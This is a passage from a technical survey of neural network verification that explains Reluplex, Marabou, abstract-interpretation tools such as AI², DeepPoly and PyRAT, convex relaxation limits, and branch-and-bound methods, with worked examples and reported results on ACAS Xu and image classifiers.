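| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

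The solver gives each network equation an extra variable that measures the error and must end up at 0, so that its own equations stay true throughout. To raise f₁, for example, the solver first pivots, exchanging f₁ with the error variable of the third equation, and then updates that error to 0. The final row is a solution in which the network returns 0.5 for x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLU is active. Raising b₁ is the only step that the ordinary simplex method lacks.

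Lowering f₁ back to 0 would also have made the first pair agree, but the 0.5 in y would then have to come from somewhere else, and a search that keeps undoing its own repairs might never end. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs of each pair, including the pivots that prepare them. When the count reaches five, a limit Katz and colleagues found by experiment, it splits the query into two cases, one with the ReLU active (b ≥ 0) and one with it inactive (b ≤ 0). Any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, because at worst it splits on every ReLU and leaves an ordinary simplex problem in each case. Reluplex is therefore sound and complete in principle, although the implementation calculates with rounded numbers. Its worst case is still exponential, and the paper also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

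### Bounds and conflicts

Reluplex avoids many splits by tightening the bounds on variables during the search. In each equation, the bounds on the variables on the right give bounds on the variable on the left. If x lies between 0 and 1 in the example, then b₂ = −x lies between −1 and 0. The second ReLU must be inactive, so f₂ is 0. The first ReLU is active, and y = f₁ is at most 1. If the query had required an output above 1, these bounds would have ruled it out without any search.

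With x between −1 and 1, both ReLUs are unstable, but assuming that one is active makes the other inactive, so one split settles both. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds settled all the others. Simplex solvers normally tighten bounds sparingly because the calculations take time, but here they were worth the time.

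Sometimes the bounds contradict each other, for example when a variable must be at least 2 and at most 1. Reluplex then backtracks past the splits that did not contribute to the contradiction, as a SAT solver does. If the contradiction follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

### Eight queries for six solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver they used for the mixed-integer version. They chose two of the ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each about whether a particular output can reach a given value. Every solver had four hours per query.

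| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 s |

According to its logs, Gurobi solved queries quickly when it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did, which suggests that case splits were the main obstacle. The SMT solvers' results are harder to interpret because those solvers use exact fractions, while Reluplex uses faster floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor performance to both this difference and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison measured how fast the solvers find one, not how fast they prove that none exists.

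### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues obtained the proofs in their main experiment, where they checked ten properties. In the following table, "clear" means the advisory "clear of conflict", and the times and splits are totals over all the networks for which the paper reports them.

| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
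| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 h | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: "clear" is not the best | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: "clear" is not the best | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
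| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 h | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | counterexample | 11 h | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 h | 227,002 |
| 10 | Distant intruder, previously "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h | 88,520 |

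The search could have nested up to 300 splits, one for each ReLU, but the longest chain averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. Even so, checking one property of one small network could take two days.

The properties are narrower than their verbal descriptions suggest. Each property applies to a box in the five-dimensional input space, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input. Property 6 needs two boxes, one on each side of the aircraft. For property 3, the intruder must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on an almost exactly opposite course. The aircraft must fly at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. At these speeds they cover the distance between them in less than a second, which is less than the interval between advisories. The box takes up about one 40-millionth of the volume of the input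 space. In property 4, the intruder's relative heading is exactly 0, so the box has no volume.

Under Property 7, the network must never advise a strong turn when the aircraft will remain vertically separated for another 100 seconds. This is a plausible rule for a pilot, since a strong turn makes little sense in that situation. Property 7 is the only property that covers its network's entire input space: every distance up to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and the full range of speeds. Reluplex could neither prove nor refute the property.

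Katz and colleagues, including two of the networks' developers, based the ten properties on the advisories one would expect, not on a written requirement such as "the aircraft must not collide". A plot of the best advisory for each position of the intruder shows large areas of a single color, but it is made from a finite number of samples and could miss stray advisories. The properties were meant to confirm that such areas contain no stray advisories, that the system gives no unnecessary turns, and that strong turns don't occur when there is plenty of time.

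Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers then decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, which meant the error was in the specification. Because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, "clear" can get the worst score after a turn advisory even if the intruder is far away.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The property covers cases where the intruder is behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction, vertical separation will be lost in 100 seconds, and the previous advisory was "weak left". In one such case, the network advised neither "weak left" nor "clear", contrary to the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

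### The same properties on the lookup tables

If the table is the reference, it should satisfy the properties too. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked this with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), the data structure that had made symbolic model checking practical in 1990. They encoded each situation's grid position in 30 bits and built BDDs for the sets of situations in which the table gives each advisory. To check a property, a program intersects the set of situations the property covers with the set in which the table gives a forbidden advisory. The property holds if the intersection is empty.

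Six of the ten properties held on every table that Boniol and colleagues checked them on, though one of the six, property 8, applies to only one table. The other four failed on at least one table. Boniol and colleagues conclude that properties proved for the networks can be false for the system the networks imitate, and ask which of the two should count as correct.

The failures are less damaging than this suggests. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, but the diagrams store only the best advisory, so they can't represent either property in its original form. Property 5 failed when the previous advisory was "weak right" or "strong right", and property 7 when it was "weak left" or "weak right". Katz and colleagues had stated both only for networks whose previous advisory is "clear", and the table for that case satisfies them. The failures do show that ACAS Xu does not always follow even a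 plausible rule like "no strong turn when vertical separation is large".

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks gave the same advisory in 92 to 99% of the situations where the table has "clear", but in only 57 to 70% of those where the table has a turn. A proof about a few boxes evidently does not rule out many disagreements elsewhere. However, these tables cover about 450 million situations, compared with the 120 million that Julian and colleagues describe, so they may belong to a different version of the system. For their single large network, Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on the turning advisories.

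The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, well below the 120 MB limit that had led to the networks. They reproduce every advisory exactly, but because they lack the scores, they can't combine the advice for several intruders.

### Local and global robustness

Not every property needs an expert who knows which advisory is right. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each component. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network with five values of δ each. The results for three of the inputs show the pattern:

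| Input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust, 57 s | robust, 609 s | not robust, 24 s | not robust, 239 s | not robust, 135 s |
| 3 | robust, 1 s | robust, 53 s | robust, 99 s | robust, 436 s | robust, 863 s |
| 5 | robust, 6 s | robust, 221 s | robust, 1,331 s | robust, 4,344 s | robust, 14,560 s |

Input 2 was also robust up to 0.1, while input 4, like input 1, was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Julian and colleagues had scaled every input variable to a range of 1 for training. If δ refers to the scaled values, δ = 0.1 corresponds to a change of about 6,000 feet either way in the distance to the intruder.

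For input 5, a tenfold increase in δ made the proof about 2,400 times slower, because a larger region usually contains more unstable ReLUs. Finding a counterexample was often quicker, because the search can stop at the first one.

The failures at inputs 1 and 4 aren't necessarily faults. The right advisory has to change from "clear" to a turn somewhere, and an input near that boundary can't be robust. Katz and colleagues therefore expect that someone will have to set an acceptable δ for each input separately. A proof of robustness shows only that the advisory is the same throughout the region, not that it's right.

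Global robustness covers all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues define it by the network's scores: whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each score may differ by at most ε. They don't require the advisory to stay the same, because any network that gives more than one advisory would fail. To check the property, they use two copies of the network, one for each input, and search for two inputs within δ of each other for which some score differs by more than ε. For an ACAS Xu network, this doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600, and the inputs are not confined to a small region that would keep most ReLUs stable. Reluplex proved global robustness only for small networks.

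### Marabou

Kuper and colleagues drew the general lesson from Reluplex that one should build solvers that can exploit a network's structure, rather than use an SMT solver as a black box. Rüdiger Ehlers's Planet, also from 2017, was another such solver. In 2019, a new implementation called Marabou replaced Reluplex. The experiments on merging neurons mentioned in the previous section used Marabou.

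*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that still splits cases as Reluplex did but replaces its central procedure. Reluplex repairs one pair at a time, while the new default, DeepSoI, adds up how far all the pairs are from agreeing and tries to reduce the total. In the worked example, the total is 0.5 after the step that raises f₁. If the total reaches 0, the solver has found a counterexample. If DeepSoI gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU it estimates has the most influence on the total.

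Reluplex calculated bounds from the simplex method's current equations. Marabou 2.0 also tracks the network's layers and calculates bounds from input to output whenever the search reaches a new case. Its default method for this comes from abstract interpretation. Marabou can also prepare a query and pass it to Gurobi, since each solver performs well on some queries where the other performs poorly.

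Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and its median memory use fell from 604 to 57 MB. These figures don't include any help from Gurobi.

Some applications go beyond checking a box around a single input. One group used Marabou to look for endless loops in the navigation of a mobile robot. They chained several copies of the network, one for each step of the robot, and required the last position to equal the first, much as bounded model checking does with the states of a circuit. Marabou found such loops, and some later occurred on the real robot. Another group studied a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster and checked whether users could get a job done earlier by misstating the resources it needs. This was impossible for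 most of the job profiles the group examined, but not all.

Marabou can also produce a proof that a separate program checks, which Katz and colleagues had named as a goal in 2017. For each case in which it finds no counterexample, it records an equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. In the simplex example above, this equation is z = s − x. Since s is at least 3 and x is at most 1, z would have to be at least 2, but z can be at most 1. A checker can confirm this without repeating the search. Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, covering more than 1.46 million cases. Its own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the cases, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

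Isac's July 2026 tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, presents the same basic loop of solving linear constraints, checking the ReLUs and splitting. Marabou's certificates still don't work with the mode that divides a query among several processors.

Reluplex could jump back over irrelevant splits, but it lacked full clause learning, a SAT-solving technique that stops the solver from running into the same contradiction again. Wu and colleagues were still working on this in 2024. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) extends Marabou to store impossible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and reuse them in later queries. This helps when searching for the largest δ at which an input is robust, because a combination that is impossible for all inputs within 0.1 is also impossible within 0.05, and the solver can skip it there.

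## AI² and DeepPoly: abstract interpretation applied to networks

Reluplex could take days to check one property of a network with 300 ReLUs, and networks that classify images often have tens of thousands. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) introduced a tool for verifying networks of that size, AI² (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence). It runs the network once on a simple shape that encloses all the allowed inputs, instead of searching through cases. If the resulting shape meets the condition on the outputs, the property holds. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), this was the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks.

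One example in the AI² paper is an image of a handwritten 8 with 84 nearly white pixels. If each of these pixels can take any 64-bit value between its original value and pure white, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images. AI² proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an 8. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, but each such layer still amounts to a matrix multiplication followed by ReLUs, so the same methods work.

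### Intervals and zonotopes

In abstract interpretation, a family of shapes is called an abstract domain. To use a domain on a ReLU network, a verifier needs one rule for the affine part of a layer, W·h + b, and another for the ReLU.

The simplest domain gives each neuron its own interval. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the opposite. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This ReLU rule is exact, but the rule for weighted sums treats the inputs as independent, so intervals gave [0, 2] instead of [0, 1] for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1].

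A zonotope represents each value as a center plus multiples of shared variables ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. If x = ε₁, then −x = −ε₁, and the two add up to exactly 0. An affine layer only multiplies and adds the coefficients, so the result is exact. A value's bounds are its center plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Stable ReLUs are exact too, because they output either 0 or their input. An unstable ReLU bends the shape, so that the result is no longer a zonotope. AI² cuts the zonotope at 0, applies the matching case to each part, and encloses the two results in a new zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this general procedure with one designed for neural networks. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, their tool, DeepZ, uses

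a·z + c + c·ε, with a = u/(u − l) and c = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

This describes a parallelogram around the graph of the ReLU. The upper edge connects the two ends of the graph, the lower edge runs parallel to it through the origin, and the new variable ε stands for the unknown position between the edges.

In the network for |x|, both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so a is 0.5 and c is 0.25. With x = ε₁, the calculation is short:

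- h₁ = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂
- h₂ = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃
- y = h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃

The two ε₁ terms cancel because both neurons depend on the same x in opposite ways. The resulting output range, [0, 1], is exact. Zonotopes can therefore prove that the output is at most 1.5, but intervals can't.

### What AI² proved

Gehr and colleagues chose ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker was allowed to brighten every pixel whose value was at least 1 − δ, each by a different amount. With six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, this gave 60 properties per dataset. The results for a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons show how much depends on the domain:

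| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| AI² with intervals | 11 of 60 |
| AI² with zonotopes | 43 of 60 |
| AI² with up to 64 zonotopes at a time | 45 of 60 |
| Reluplex, one hour per property | 0 of 60 |

In the third version, AI² keeps the parts of a cut zonotope separate and merges them only when there are more than 64. Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the 60 properties, so no tool could have proved them all. Reluplex did well on networks with up to 600 neurons, where both tools proved roughly the same properties. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, Reluplex proved 3 properties, and AI² proved 57 with up to 64 zonotopes.

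The largest convolutional network in the experiments had 53,000 neurons. AI² took at most a minute and a half per run on the MNIST convolutional network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. On the MNIST network, AI² proved 80% of the properties with δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045 when it used zonotopes, and none when it used intervals. Shapes more precise than zonotopes were too slow. General polyhedra, which are defined by lists of linear inequalities, took several days on even the smallest networks.

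Gehr and colleagues also used AI² to compare three training methods meant to protect a network against a particular attack. The attack calculates a direction in which a small change to the image is likely to change the network's answer, then moves the image one step in that direction. For each of 20 images, they looked for the longest step up to which AI² could prove that the answer stays the same. The average was 0.026 without protection, 0.031 and 0.042 with two of the methods, and 0.209 with the third. These proofs cover only images along a single line, so they give little assurance against attacks in other directions.

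### One line above and one below

AI² used zonotopes from a library of domains for ordinary programs. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) designed a domain specifically for networks and built it into a tool called DeepPoly. DeepPoly bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons.

The bounds for an unstable ReLU come from the triangle relaxation. For z in [l, u], with l below 0 and u above 0, three inequalities hold:

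- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower bounds for each such ReLU. If it kept both, a neuron in the next layer that adds up p of these ReLUs would have 2ᵖ ways to combine their lower bounds, and the number would grow with every layer. DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound if u is at most −l, and z otherwise, because this choice leaves the smaller area.

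DeepPoly represents an affine layer exactly, as an equation. To calculate a neuron's numerical limits, it starts from this equation and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's linear bound. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left, then substitutes their limits. In the network for |x|, the upper bounds are h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. When DeepPoly adds them, x cancels and the output is at most 1. Both lower bounds are 0, so the range is again [0, 1].

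The result isn't always exact. The worked example in the paper begins with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), s = h₁ + h₂.

Each ReLU receives a value between −2 and 2 and outputs at most 2, so intervals give s ≤ 4. DeepPoly uses the bounds h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them gives s ≤ x₁ + 2, and since x₁ ≤ 1, s ≤ 3. The value of s never actually exceeds 2.

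Singh and colleagues continue the example through another layer to two final outputs and want to prove that the first is always higher. DeepPoly computes a range of [1, 5.5] for the first and [0, 2] for the second. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the claim. But DeepPoly can treat the difference between the outputs as one more neuron and trace it back to the inputs. The difference lies in [1, 4], so the first output is always higher.

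### What DeepPoly proved

For each dataset, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images and kept those the network classified correctly. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε. The table shows the share of images for which each tool proved that the classification stays the same, and the average time where the paper reports it.

| Network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
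|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37%, 17 s | 43%, 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33%, 46 s | 40%, 331 s |

DeepPoly was also up to seven times faster than DeepZ on the fully connected networks. It was slower on the convolutional ones, because most of their weights are zero and zonotope analysis benefits more from this. DeepZ was also occasionally slightly more precise. With ε = 0.2, it proved 79% of cases on the network with 34,688 units, compared with 78% for DeepPoly.

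The large convolutional networks had been trained to be easy to verify, which explains how a network with 88,500 units could reach 97%. The size of ε matters as much as the size of the network. Ordinary digital photographs have 256 levels of brightness per color, about 0.004 apart on this scale. A change of 0.001 is too small to reach the next level, so the proofs for the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks cover no photograph that a normal image file could store except the original. With ε = 0.008, each value can move by about two levels.

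DeepPoly could also handle rotations, even though the set of rotated images isn't a box. Singh and colleagues proved that a network with 610 hidden units still recognizes a particular image of a 3 if every pixel first changes by up to 0.001 and the image is then rotated by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all the rotated images would have been far too large, so they divided the angles into 220 ranges of half a degree, calculated a box for each range from 300 smaller steps, and ran DeepPoly on each box. This took about eight minutes for one image.

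### PyRAT, and the answer "unknown"

If the final shape contains a forbidden output, that output may be a spurious counterexample. Reluplex would keep searching until it proved the property or found a real counterexample, but AI² and DeepPoly only report that they could not prove it, so they are incomplete, though sound.

PyRAT, a current tool of this family, has been under development since 2019 at CEA, a French public research organization. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) lists four possible answers: true, false, unknown and timeout. PyRAT tries random inputs and known attacks on the real network before the analysis begins, so that it can answer "false".

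PyRAT can run several domains side by side and intersect their results. For example, when x is between −1 and 3, the true output range of the network for |x| is [0, 3]. Intervals give [0, 4], zonotopes give [−0.5, 3], and DeepPoly's rules give [−1, 3]. DeepPoly's lower limit is negative because DeepPoly uses x instead of 0 as the lower bound for ReLU(x). All three ranges are sound, so the output must lie in their intersection, which is exactly [0, 3].

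PyRAT can also add the inequalities ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z to DeepZ's parallelogram, which cuts it down to the triangle. Lemesle and colleagues call the result a constrained zonotope. Its limits take longer to compute because PyRAT has to solve an optimization problem for each one. But every intermediate solution gives a valid limit, so PyRAT can stop at any point and remain sound.

Lemesle and colleagues tested these domains on 186 ACAS Xu properties from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, with 116 seconds per property:

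| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Unknown or timeout | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 s |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, dividing the input region | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 s |

A single pass is very fast but decides few of these properties, because the input regions are large and leave many ReLUs unstable. In the last row, PyRAT divides the region whenever the answer is "unknown" and analyzes the parts separately. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for images. On a network with 2.5 million parameters for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, zonotopes proved none of 100 local robustness properties. Constrained zonotopes proved 8, and dividing the input region added none. Case splits on ReLUs raised the number to 32. Counterexamples disproved another 12, and 56 remained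 undecided.

PyRAT came third in VNN-COMP in 2023 and second in 2024, behind α,β-CROWN, which combines computed bounds with case splits. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), PyRAT took part in all the benchmarks in 2025. Lemesle and colleagues report a project with the energy company Technip Energies in which PyRAT verified a small network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms.

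Every domain needs its own rules for each kind of layer, and a single wrong rule would invalidate the proofs that rely on it. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) is about checking such rules automatically. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) is about running the analyses on whole arrays of numbers, and *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is about making the analyses faster.

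### How tight the bounds can get

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is only one way to compute |x|, and interval analysis might do better on another. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a limit on this improvement. If a ReLU network gives the same output for several inputs, the smallest box containing those inputs always contains a smaller box for which interval analysis still can't rule out that output.

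For |x|, the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1, and the smallest box containing them is [−1, 1]. On the smaller range [−0.5, 0.5], interval analysis still gives an upper bound of 1, although |x| is at most 0.5 there. Another network for |x| may have a smaller error, but by the theorem no ReLU network for |x| eliminates it. The theorem doesn't establish how much smaller the inner box is, so the error could be slight.

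DeepPoly discards one side of each triangle. A better tool might keep the whole triangle for every neuron and find the best bound that all the triangles together allow. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large class of existing verifiers approximate this best bound. They also computed it exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

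For some images, a verifier can't prove that the network is robust and an attack can't find a counterexample, so nobody knows whether it is robust. Salman and colleagues found that even the best possible bounds of this kind didn't significantly reduce the number of these undecided images. They called this a convex relaxation barrier, because the cause seems to lie in the triangles themselves rather than in how a particular tool uses them.

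The network with s = h₁ + h₂ is a small example of the barrier. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, so s is 2. But the triangle for inputs between −2 and 2 allows an output of up to 1.5 when the input is 1. Two such outputs add up to 3, so keeping the full triangles doesn't improve on DeepPoly's bound.

One way past the barrier is to look at a neuron's separate inputs instead of only their sum. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can't exceed 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives s ≤ 2, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this type. In its experiments, a fast algorithm that uses them outperformed the best possible algorithm based on triangles.

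kPoly, an extension of DeepPoly, takes another approach and relaxes several neurons together. In the same network, h₁ reaches 2 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and h₂ is then 0. Separate triangles for each neuron can't express this dependence, but a joint relaxation can include the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that joint relaxations remain incomplete for ReLU networks in general, even if they describe all the neurons in each layer together as tightly as a convex region can.

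A verifier that encloses each layer's outputs in a convex region can fail to prove a true property, however tight the regions are. For example, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), whose sum is |x|, and let a second layer compute the smaller of the two, which is h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The result is always 0 because at least one of the two neurons is always inactive. However, x = 1 gives the pair (1, 0) and x = −1 gives (0, 1), and any convex region that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), for which the second layer outputs 0.5. The verifier therefore can't prove that the output is always 0.

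The proof also covers relaxations that span any fixed number of layers. But the same paper shows that rewriting a network into an equivalent one can make a joint relaxation exact, which is impossible with single-neuron relaxations. When a verifier splits the input region to reach a definite answer, joint relaxations also need fewer pieces.

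## α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT: case splits combined with computed bounds

Reluplex always reaches an answer in principle but is slow, while DeepPoly is fast but often returns "unknown". The leading verifiers combine the two approaches. They compute bounds for the whole input region and, if these are too loose, split an unstable ReLU into its active and inactive cases and compute new bounds for each.

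### Planet: a linear program before every choice

Planet, introduced by Ehlers (2017) in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, is an early combination of this kind. Ehlers modified the SAT solver Minisat to choose which ReLUs are active. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program (a list of linear inequalities) to check whether the choices so far could still allow a counterexample. The program uses the exact linear rule for each ReLU that Minisat has decided and the triangle relaxation for the others. If the program has no solution, Minisat can rule out every way of completing the current choices.

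Planet therefore has partial information about every ReLU from the start, unlike an ordinary SMT solver. Drawing the triangles requires bounds on each neuron's input. Planet first computes these bounds with interval arithmetic, then tightens them by minimizing and maximizing each neuron's value with a linear program. The tighter bounds give smaller triangles, and Planet can repeat the linear programming step with those.

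A contradiction often depends on only a few of the choices, so Planet looks for those before it adds a clause. It lets the linear program violate each choice by some amount and minimizes the total violation. It then strictly enforces the choice with the largest violation and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution remains. The choices it has enforced by then contradict each other, and the new clause contains only them. Planet also passes interval bounds through the network after each choice, which is much faster than solving a linear program and may already settle other ReLUs.

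Ehlers tested Planet on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. In 500 queries, he looked for the largest change to the inputs that leaves the prediction the same. The SMT solver Yices and the commercial solver Gurobi were too slow to be practical on their own. When Ehlers added Planet's triangle inequalities to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, while Yices remained slower. Much of Planet's speed advantage therefore came from the relaxation these inequalities define.

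On a network for handwritten digits, Planet took 107 seconds to prove that changing pixels by up to 8% can't make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. It had no answer after four hours when changes of up to 12% were allowed. As with NeVer, queries near the true limit were the hardest. Planet found images for which the network's score for "2" exceeds every other score by 20 or 30, and it proved in under five minutes that no image reaches a lead of 50. It ran out of time on a lead of 35.

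### Verification as a search for a minimum

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function. To verify y ≤ 5.5, for example, one adds a final layer that computes 5.5 − y and checks whether its minimum is at least 0.

Branch and bound keeps a list of cases, which at first contains only the full input region. For each case, it computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound is positive, the case can't contain a counterexample, and the algorithm removes it from the list. The algorithm also tries individual inputs, and any input that gives a negative output is a counterexample. It splits the remaining cases and computes new bounds for the parts.

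A verifier is then defined by which case it examines next, how it splits that case and how it computes the bounds. Reluplex and Planet split cases in the same way, but Planet's bounds are tighter. If a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 1, Reluplex's relaxation allows any output up to 1 even when the input is −1, where Planet's triangle relaxation allows only 0.

Bunel and colleagues saw room for improvement in Planet too, because it builds its triangles once and never updates them. After a split, each case covers fewer inputs, so many neurons vary less and their triangles could be smaller. Their new verifiers recalculate all the limits for every case. The best of them, BaBSB, splits the range of one input at a time. It estimates the effect of each possible split with a fast, rough bound and chooses the most promising one.

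BaBSB solved 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but it needed far fewer cases. Using the rough bounds to choose each split, instead of halving the longest input range, reduced the number of cases by about a factor of ten.

As with PyRAT, dividing input ranges works well for ACAS Xu but not for images. A network that takes a small color photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one of them changes very little. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a later paper by the same group, therefore returns to splitting ReLUs for convolutional networks, with a new rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

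The general algorithm in the 2017 paper discards a case once its bound is good enough, without recording why. Reluplex and Planet both analyze conflicts to find combinations of splits that can't lead to a counterexample. Most later branch-and-bound verifiers dropped this conflict analysis, which comes from SAT solving.

### Mixed-integer programming with tight limits

The mixed-integer encoding in the Reluplex experiments relied on a very large constant M. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used each neuron's own limits instead. For a ReLU with input x between l and u and output y, the conditions are

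y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

When the solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, these limits give exactly the triangle relaxation. If x lies between −1 and 1, the output at x = 0 is then at most 0.5, whereas M = 1,000 allowed values up to 500.

Stable ReLUs need no variable a, so it helps to find as many as possible before the search. Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with interval arithmetic. They then use slower linear programs only for neurons that still seem unstable, because tighter bounds would not help once a neuron is known to be stable.

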